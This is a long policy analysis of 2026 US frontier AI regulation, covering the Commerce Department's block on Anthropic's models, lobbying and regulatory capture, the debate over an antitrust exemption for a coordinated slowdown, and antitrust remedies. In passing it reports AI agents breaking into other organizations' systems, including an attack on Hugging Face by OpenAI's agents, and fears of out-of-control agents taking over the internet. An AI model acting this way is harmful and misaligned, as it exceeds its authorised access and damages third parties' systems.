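In the summer of 2026 the US government came close to licensing frontier models without passing a law. It did so because Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the order stated that it didn't create any mandatory licensing or preclearance. A classified threshold would determine which models the order covered, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, so a small developer couldn't look up whether its model was covered.

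Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The department probably used a type of letter that imposes an export license immediately, without the usual public comment. It had used such letters for advanced chips, but never before to control access to an AI model.

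A tester, reportedly from Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models.

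Two weeks later, on June 26, the Commerce Department partly reversed the block by letting "trusted partners", a list of major American firms and government agencies, use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Both models returned in full on July 1.

The new system also affected OpenAI. On the day Mythos partly returned, the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a general release on July 8.

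In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that none of these steps created a licensing system alone, but together they amounted to one in practice. Developers had learned what could happen to a company that refused a voluntary request. He worries that a president could secretly approve one company's model and hold back its competitor's. Two months later, in the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that nobody outside the process yet knew which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

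### Who gained and who lost

Anthropic lost its two best models for 19 days. Losing all its revenue for that time would have cost it $3.4 billion, based on the annual rate of $65 billion that it reached by August. The actual loss was surely much smaller, since its older models stayed on sale. Anthropic could afford it, as investors had valued the company at more than $900 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Its successful share offering in November suggests that the interruption did no lasting harm. OpenAI lost 12 days of general sales.

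The leaders therefore lost in the short run, which counts against the idea that they control their regulators. But some large companies gained. OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5 while Anthropic's best models were unavailable, and the trusted partners had Mythos 5 before anyone else. A smaller bank or software company had to wait while its biggest competitors used the strongest hacking model available to look for security flaws in their own systems.

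Access to information was a longer-lasting advantage. The White House finished its framework on August 1 and showed it to selected companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked for its publication, arguing that secrecy entrenched the largest laboratories. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy had already sued for information. A company that has read the rules can design its tests to pass, while one that hasn't may discover a problem after announcing a launch date.

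Access to officials also mattered. Reddie notes that the finding about Fable reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive. Amazon owned part of Anthropic and had little reason to hurt it, but a start-up that found the same flaw in a large company's model probably couldn't have got the government's attention so quickly.

Foreign rivals may have gained the most. War on the Rocks published a warning that each unpredictable pause pushes customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reached a similar view. That shift would make the American market less concentrated, though perhaps not in a way policymakers in Washington wanted. Reddie adds that export restrictions had so far not covered open-weight models.

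The episode is a poor test of licensing because it lasted only a few weeks, involved two large companies, and had no published standard, application process or right of appeal. It does show how a secret, informal system favors companies with contacts, even when those companies are also the first it harms. If developers can't avoid some government control over releases, smaller ones have the most to gain from written rules.

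### What the companies lobbied for

The capture claim also makes a prediction about conduct. If safety rules protect large developers from competition, large developers should want them.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

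OpenAI's opposition is notable because Altman had asked Congress for licensing the year before. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in June 2023 that OpenAI was already lobbying officials in Brussels to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. A company gives up very little by asking for a distant law while resisting one that is about to pass.

The fight over SB 1047 is consistent with the theory of regulatory capture. The bill exempted small developers, so it gave large ones little protection from them, and Stigler would have expected large developers to oppose a rule that cost them money and hardly affected anyone else. The fight does refute a cruder claim, common in 2023, that large companies welcome any safety rule because they can afford it.

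Political spending supports the same conclusion. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. It had also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill.

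By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the federal government to test frontier models. They may have been sincerely alarmed, since their agents had recently broken into other organizations' systems. They may also have wanted one predictable federal process instead of state laws and surprise letters from the Commerce Department. After the June restrictions, some people in the industry were nostalgic for the Biden administration's approach to regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay critical of licensing, suggests that the export controls might have helped Anthropic by creating a precedent for the licensing system it wanted. That is possible, but the theory is hard to test because it treats both a company's victories and the loss of its best product as evidence of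 clever strategy.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and asked what they thought regulatory capture would look like. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems lawmakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

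The experts in the seventeen interviews mainly worried that large companies would prevent effective rules, which is nearly the opposite of Andreessen's fear that those companies would write rules to keep others out. Seventeen interviews can't measure how much influence companies have, and experts can be wrong about it, but the lobbying record up to 2025 fits their version better than his. That record supports the antimonopoly camp's view that large companies have too much power over lawmakers, but it weakens the claim that catastrophic-risk policy is mainly those companies' project. It doesn't weaken the claim that they use the issue to set the agenda, because a company could talk about extinction to draw attention away from copyright or market power without wanting strict rules on either.

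### Telling capture from sincere concern

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of its motives if a selfish company and a worried one would both support it. Suppose someone considers the two motives equally likely, and thinks 80 percent of selfish companies and 90 percent of worried ones would back an exemption for start-ups. A company's support for the exemption should then raise the probability that it is sincerely worried only from 50 to 53 percent. If 20 percent of selfish companies and 60 percent of worried ones would back a rule that cost them more than it cost their rivals, support for that rule should raise the probability from 50 to 75 percent. These percentages are guesses, but they illustrate why some observations deserve more attention than others.

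| What to watch | Expected from capture | Expected from sincere concern |
|---|---|---|
| An amendment keeps the safety duty but removes the company's advantage | The company drops its support | The company still supports the bill |
| A rule would cost the company more than its rivals | Opposition | Support, or at least acceptance |
| A public agency offers to replace tests designed by the industry | Resistance or delay | Support, including for its budget |
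| A binding bill is close to passing | Quiet lobbying to weaken it | The same position in private as in public |
| No law applies | Little costly safety work | Costly work that rivals don't match |

Anthropic does fairly well on this list. It supported SB 53 while larger competitors held back, it wants a threshold that it expects to affect it more than anyone else, and it hopes that a government agency will eventually do the testing. OpenAI's record is more mixed, since it made two costly pauses in 2026 but lobbied against SB 1047 and the EU's rules. Neither company has faced the first test in the table, which is the most informative. The bills now before Congress could provide that test if, for example, someone proposed that evaluators publish their test methods so that any newcomer could use them.

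Even a sincere company can distort a law in its own favor, so in the long run the most useful evidence will be about the market: how many developers approach a threshold and then stop growing or sell themselves, whether customers avoid exempt suppliers, and how often new companies reach the frontier in places with strict rules compared with places without them.

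## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for slowing AI

If frontier AI developers want to be more careful but none will slow down alone, they could try slowing down together, though that might be illegal in the United States. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the government to relax antitrust law slightly so that rivals could discuss a joint slowdown. The request brought the fear of rogue AI into conflict with the fear of corporate power.

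### From the essay to the lawsuit

The idea was already circulating. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They wanted the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had also been working on a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. Earlier in the year, senators added one to the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

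Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He didn't want to stop development, but he thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

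Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step raises antitrust problems, and Amodei conceded that parts of it were "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety.

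A waiver that lets companies talk is much narrower than permission to agree on a limit to the speed of AI development, though the second step would eventually need both. The two were often conflated in the debate that followed. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown itself.

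Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all welcomed the essay on the day it appeared. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

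Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, responded at Georgetown University on September 15. He didn't name Anthropic, but he said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He argued that the regulation would protect them from new competitors and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the combination. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and that he said President Trump would set federal AI policy. Law360 reported that the Trump administration also criticized the idea, calling it "moat-digging". David Sacks had already accused Amodei of seeking regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with.

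Ferguson's suspicion has a sound economic basis. Cartels tend to break down because members secretly cheat and high profits attract newcomers. Outside evaluators would make cheating harder, and a licensing system could keep newcomers out, so companies that wanted a durable cartel would ask for much the same things as companies that wanted a durable pause. Anthropic's framework weakens the comparison, since it exempts most smaller developers and would leave them free to catch up. Schiff, who has no AI company to protect, also sought the exemption and later introduced a licensing bill.

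The exemption in the defense bill hasn't become law, and it's uncertain whether the final text will include it. On November 17 the columnist Todd Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill in a form that wouldn't harm the AI chip industry. On December 3 The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still considering stricter chip controls for the bill.

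### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so that subscribers got less for their money. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

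They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, so they argue from public statements that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also use the request for a waiver as evidence. They reason that if Amodei thought the companies needed one, he knew the plan was legally risky, and that the companies showed intent by going ahead without it.

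This is clever, but it may not be enough. An executive can praise a plan without promising to carry it out, and Amodei had written that the second step would need government support. Lehane's remark is probably more useful to the plaintiffs because it concerns actual work between rivals. But rivals can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down, and Lehane didn't mention SpaceXAI, the company against which the evidence looks weakest.

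The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. If 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a year's slowdown makes the service worth 5 percent less to them, each loses $12, or $120 million in total, which the court would triple to $360 million. To calculate actual damages, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement. That will be hard because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still overtaking one another in the rankings in October and November.

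The plaintiffs object to private agreements between the companies, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They don't claim that the companies invented the danger, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if the most powerful companies controlled its safety through private agreements. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't mind companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. American law generally protects such lobbying, even when competitors do it together and the rules they want would reduce competition, so the companies could still campaign for a law that would slow all of them.

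The court doesn't appear to have ruled on any of these points yet.

### Why the law is strict about output

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price-fixing and promises among rivals to limit output, fall under the per se rule, which makes them illegal whatever the reason for them. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn both outright because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high."

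The AI policy researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause has the same form. Competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. A pause could also be profitable even if the companies had good intentions. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from its current model and spends $3 billion a year on building the next. During a pause it could save much of the $3 billion, and if every serious rival had also stopped, its customers would have no better model to switch to. A judge could therefore learn little from the companies' profits about why they had agreed to pause.

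The per se rule has exceptions. In the NCAA case, which concerned limits on televised college football, the Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams have to agree on some things to play at all, though the NCAA still lost. AI companies would find it hard to claim the same exception, since they build models without agreeing with each other on anything.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defense. The main precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, and the society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". By passing the Act, Congress had decided that competition serves the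 public, so a defendant couldn't excuse a restraint by arguing that competition was dangerous in its industry. People who worry about race dynamics in AI make almost exactly the argument that the Court rejected.

Felstead suggests that a court might treat AI more leniently because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, and the engineers' society still lost its case. A better distinction is that the society banned competitive bidding indefinitely on every job, whether or not the job was dangerous. A pause could cover only models that had failed a particular test, and end once their developers had fixed the problem. A judge might see that as more like a product recall than a cartel.

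The companies could also argue that a pause would improve their products by giving subscribers a safer assistant. A court can weigh that improvement under the rule of reason, but the rule is much less suited to counting benefits to outsiders, such as a hospital that avoids a cyberattack but has never been the developer's customer. Preventing harm to outsiders is the best economic reason for a joint slowdown, but it may therefore be one of the least useful in court.

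### Three versions of a pause

The most developed plan for a coordinated pause comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. The developers would then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once the models met safety thresholds set in advance. Felstead compares the antitrust risk of three versions of the plan.

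| Version | What the developers commit to | Antitrust risk | Pressure to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | Nothing. Each decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Public opinion |
| Shared auditor | Each signs its own contract with one auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate | The contract with the auditor |
| Formal agreement | Each promises the others that it will stop | High, and possibly illegal per se | Obligations to every other developer |

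OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were voluntary and legally simple, but its rivals were free to carry on. Felstead cites the open letter of 2023 as an example of how little persuasion achieves. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, which asked every laboratory to pause for six months, but none did.

The shared auditor is a cleverer design because the developers never sign anything with each other. It is still risky, since one company's failed test would stop another company's work. American courts have dealt with similar arrangements, which lawyers call hub-and-spoke conspiracies. In the 1990s Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one by one, to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker wanted to know that its competitors would do the same. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the makers had in effect agreed with each other. AI developers would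 also want to know that their rivals had signed. As Felstead recounts, Anthropic's research institute wrote earlier in 2026 that the company expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. That condition is sensible for safety, but a plaintiff could use it as evidence that the separate contracts were connected.

The formal agreement is the option most likely to work but also the hardest to defend in court, largely for the same reasons. A developer will stop only if it believes that its rivals have stopped, so the developers need a clear commitment, a duty to report failed tests, and some way to check compliance. They also need rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. All this produces a written record of rivals telling each other about their products and limiting what they make, which is evidence that plaintiffs in an ordinary cartel case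 might spend years looking for.

Penalties have the same double effect. Suppose a developer could gain $1 billion by secretly training a model during a pause, and auditors would catch it half the time. A fine would have to exceed $2 billion to discourage cheating, because the developer would pay it only half the time. A small fine would do nothing for safety, but if a contract fined a company over $2 billion for developing a product, it would be very hard to deny that the contract limits output.

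OpenAI's charter contains a vague promise of this kind, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that is close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026) observes in an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but that assisting a rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and so an agreement. The charter doesn't define a careful rival or specify how close to AGI the rival must be. Because of this vagueness, OpenAI may never have to do anything a court could object to, but nobody can rely on the promise either.

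### How wide the legal opening should be

Felstead wants a narrow legal mechanism for safety agreements rather than a general exemption, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. He thinks the concentration of the AI industry is a good reason for antitrust authorities to keep watching it. His main argument is that legal uncertainty deters companies from cooperating even where they would probably win in court. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government approves.

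As a possible example, he cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. They used only models that were already public, perhaps because sharing unreleased ones would have attracted the authorities' attention. The companies could also have been protecting trade secrets, so the example is suggestive at best. *Buist* is better evidence for Felstead, because public support for a slowdown was enough to get four companies sued within a week.

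In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks the argument over a waiver makes the law look more restrictive than it is. He says companies can already work together on safety in several ways, with varying degrees of legal protection and government oversight. This fits Felstead's list of possible joint projects, most of which are unrelated to output. Companies could test one another's models, report accidents, share research methods or pool computing power for safety tests. None of this requires delaying a product, although sharing details of unreleased models could help companies coordinate in other ways.

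Hanley and Rao, writing from the antimonopoly side, take the harder view that the request for an exemption is a ruse. Altman's decision not to wait for one gives them some support, because a company that can cooperate without an exemption has a weaker claim to need it. But he may have been willing to take a legal risk, and the lawsuit followed within days. Hanley and Rao want structured safety talks as a temporary measure "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Their position is coherent, because rivals can discuss how to test for loss of control without promising to release fewer models, but it leaves the hardest case, a binding slowdown, to the government.

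Most antitrust specialists seem to think Congress shouldn't create an exemption. In November, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of them from across the political spectrum whether an agreement among AI companies to slow down needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. The Chamber, a business lobby, selected the group, so the replies are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

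The experts' reasons differed more than their conclusions. One thought that rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another said that the major developers had already proved they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance. A third doubted that the authorities could lawfully weigh safety against competition after *Professional Engineers*, and feared that companies would soon bring other social goals into antitrust cases. That expert still preferred guidance to a statute because the agencies can change guidance when the technology changes. Only a few seemed at all open to an exemption. One of them worried that, without an exemption or guidance, explicit coordination would lead to a "slippery slope".

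The experts' replies leave open whether a joint slowdown is a good idea. Someone could agree with them about the law and still believe that AI developers urgently need to slow down, and would then conclude that the government must require it.

### The alternatives

The main legal options differ in how much safety work they allow and how much collusion they might hide.

| Option | Safety coordination it permits | Room for collusion |
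|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Joint testing and research, perhaps pauses of a described kind | Small if the guidelines are specific |
| Business review letter | One plan that the companies have described in advance | Small, because the government sees the plan |
| Standard-setting body | Common tests and a minimum level of safety | Moderate, mostly through standards that exclude rivals |
| Amended joint-research law | Temporary pauses tied to a particular danger | Moderate, depending on who reviews them |
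| Broad exemption | Almost any slowdown | Large |
| Legal duty to stop | Compulsory pauses for every covered developer | Small between companies, though they can lobby over the rule |

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, calling them outdated. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several people had asked them to protect safety work. Ferguson could therefore consistently reject an exemption and support new guidelines. These could explain when the agencies would evaluate a pause under the rule of reason, but they wouldn't bind a judge or prevent subscribers from suing.

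A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter on whether the department would challenge it. Two of the Chamber's experts recommended such letters, and one stressed that they should be prompt. The letters would suit a shared auditor, because the companies could set out which tests would trigger a pause and how long it might last. Officials could object to unnecessary terms, such as a ban on price cuts during the pause. But a letter covers only the department's own intentions, so a state attorney general or the plaintiffs in *Buist* could still sue. The companies would also need an administration willing to approve a pause.

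**Standard-setting bodies.** One of the Chamber's experts thought a standards organization could deal with safety under current law. Engineers from many companies would agree on how to test a model for abilities such as copying itself, and perhaps on a minimum score. Each company would decide whether to comply, though customers or insurers could insist on compliance. This could discourage careless releases, but it would do little about dangerous models that a company trains and keeps for its own use. If the members promised not to sell any model that failed, the standard would start to look like an agreement on output.

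Companies can also use standards to exclude rivals. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with their own supporters, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of the association's model code. A frontier developer could similarly support a test that open-weights models can't pass. Giving votes to academics, customers and small developers would reduce the danger, as long as no company could recruit enough of them to control the result.

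The National Cooperative Research and Production Act directs courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to plaintiffs' actual losses. In the hypothetical subscription example, the companies would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, as a pause would. Felstead suggests a narrow amendment to permit restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific danger, with a time limit and an open review process.

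Much would depend on who conducted the review. If the companies could certify for themselves that a danger remained, they could extend a profitable pause for as long as they liked. Requiring an independent official to approve every extension would make that harder, but the official would need enough technical staff to judge whether the danger was real. Felstead's other model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar exemption for sharing information about AI accidents would allow less coordination but also leave less room for abuse, since no company would have to stop selling anything.

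An American exemption, however broad, would also leave foreign antitrust law in place. The EU has its own ban on anticompetitive agreements, so companies that sell in Europe would have to justify a pause there separately.

A statute could require developers to stop work when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and they could obey it without making any agreement with each other. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because compliance with a binding law "is plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". The duty would also cover developers that had refused to join a voluntary plan. Companies would still lobby over the threshold, and a badly drafted duty could entrench them, as licensing could. But they would have to make their case to legislators instead of negotiating the terms in private, and newcomers and critics could object.

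Amodei has since moved in this direction. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include testing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still considered it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development altogether. He noted that the White House had by then recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. The administration's hostility to the exemption therefore hadn't extended to his whole plan.

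In June Felstead saw no sign that a law of this kind was imminent. By December there was a draft, the SAFE AI Act, which according to Hashim and colleagues would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028. Amodei's September essay warned of 6 to 12 months, a period that ends between March and September 2027. Anyone who takes that warning seriously would need a faster arrangement in the meantime, probably a business review letter for a shared auditor, even though the letter would not protect the companies from lawsuits by their own subscribers.

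## What antitrust remedies could do, and their effect on safety

A joint slowdown would leave the leading AI companies as powerful as before, whether a law required it or the companies agreed on it themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman offer the most complete plan for reducing that power. They would separate some layers of the AI stack, make companies serve all customers on equal terms, require competing systems to work together, and have governments provide computing power of their own. They count takeovers among the harms of concentration, but leave merger control to ordinary antitrust law. They chose these tools to address monopoly, so the effect on rogue AI is a separate question.

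### What each tool would change

A separation rule keeps a company out of certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that a railroad couldn't favor its own coal over a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a similar rule for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could rent out computing power but not sell the models and applications that run on it. A cloud company would then have no reason to give its own models cheaper or earlier access to chips. The rule would be fairly easy to enforce, because it depends only on whether a company owns a forbidden business. Narechania and Sitaraman are less sure about separating the cloud from chip design, where integration may have technical benefits.

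Separating cloud and model businesses can raise prices if neither faces much competition. Suppose customers buy 100 − *P* units of an AI service at a price of *P* dollars, and each unit costs $20 to supply. A monopolist that owned both the cloud and the model would make the most profit by charging $60. If a court split it into two monopolies, the cloud company would charge the model developer $60 a unit, and the developer would add its own margin and charge customers $80. Economists call this double marginalization. Competition in either business or a limit on the cloud company's price would reduce it. If the separation rule also covered shareholdings, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic, and developers would lose a major source of funding.

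Equal-access rules let a company keep both businesses but make it treat outside customers as it treats its own divisions. Cloud providers would have to publish their prices and serve any customer, and the same duty could apply to chips, datasets and models. These rules reduce a company's power to exclude rivals, but they are harder to enforce than separation because a regulator has to compare contracts, and a start-up may be afraid to complain about a company it depends on. Publishing prices also makes it easier for the three big cloud companies to avoid a price war, because each can see exactly what the other two charge.

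Interoperability rules reduce a company's power over customers it already has. American telephone companies had to let people keep their numbers when they changed provider, which made leaving much easier. With a common programming interface, an application could switch from an OpenAI model to a Google one with little rewriting. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest making rivals use federated learning, in which several companies train one shared model while each keeps its data on its own machines. This would weaken the advantage of having the most users, but it could expose personal information. A standard written this year also might not suit next year's models.

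Merger control stops a company from buying market power that it would otherwise have to earn. A dominant company can buy start-ups before they become serious rivals, and investors who expect such a buyout may put less money into start-ups because they would miss the larger profits that come later. But buyouts are also one of the main ways founders and investors get paid, so very strict merger control could discourage them too.

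Public computing power would give researchers and start-ups an alternative to the big cloud companies. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips cost about $175 million a year. A government could use them to give 500 university groups 20 chips each for the year, or to train one model of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about nine and a half months. But $175 million is less than 0.03 percent of the $660 billion that the five largest US technology firms are forecast to invest in 2026, so a program of this size would hardly affect prices. Narechania and Sitaraman expect a public cloud to increase competition only marginally. They also warn against a "public" program that just buys time from the big cloud companies, because the subsidy would strengthen those companies.

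### The Google search remedies

Enforcement so far has been more modest than this program. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser. He let Google keep paying Apple and others to feature its search engine, but he banned exclusive deals for both search and its Gemini chatbot. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results.

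ChatGPT didn't exist when the Justice Department sued Google in 2020, but generative AI became central to the remedies. Mehta saw it as a new source of competition for Google, which was one of his reasons for restraint, and also as the next market Google might dominate. Gail Slater, who then ran the department's Antitrust Division, quoted him on the second point in a speech that month, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*. She said he held that Google "cannot use the same anticompetitive playbook" for generative AI, and that he counted AI companies among the competitors that could receive Google's data.

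A chatbot needs an index of the web to answer questions about current events. The data Mehta ordered Google to share could give developers an alternative to Microsoft's Bing, but only if it is good enough and Google supplies it promptly.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the verdict but to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Several states want a ban on all payments for default placement. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict. Both sides asked jointly for a hearing as early as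 December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The two sides are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the existing order.

American judges have been unwilling to break up technology companies. In September 2026 a judge in Virginia let Google keep its advertising exchange and imposed rules on its conduct instead. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with the European Commission's view that only a sale would fix the same behavior. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US authorities have so far lost all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come. Separating cloud companies from AI models in the United States would therefore probably require an act of Congress.

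### Nvidia, Hugging Face and Run:ai

The biggest current test of merger control is Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million open AI models and 500,000 datasets, and 18 million developers use it, according to a Taiwanese news report, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Nvidia announced the deal on September 3, 2026, and expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. It has promised to keep the platform open to users of other companies' chips and clouds.

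The HHI is no help here, because Hugging Face sells no chips and the deal would leave Nvidia's share of the chip market unchanged. The danger is that Nvidia could steer Hugging Face's users towards its own chips, for instance by making models work best with its CUDA software. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) puts Hugging Face's revenue at $150 million a year. If steering brought in an extra $1 billion in profit on chips, it would be worthwhile even if Hugging Face lost all of that revenue. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which suggests that Nvidia expects most of the benefit to come from somewhere other than Hugging Face's sales, although investors have paid extravagant prices for many AI companies.

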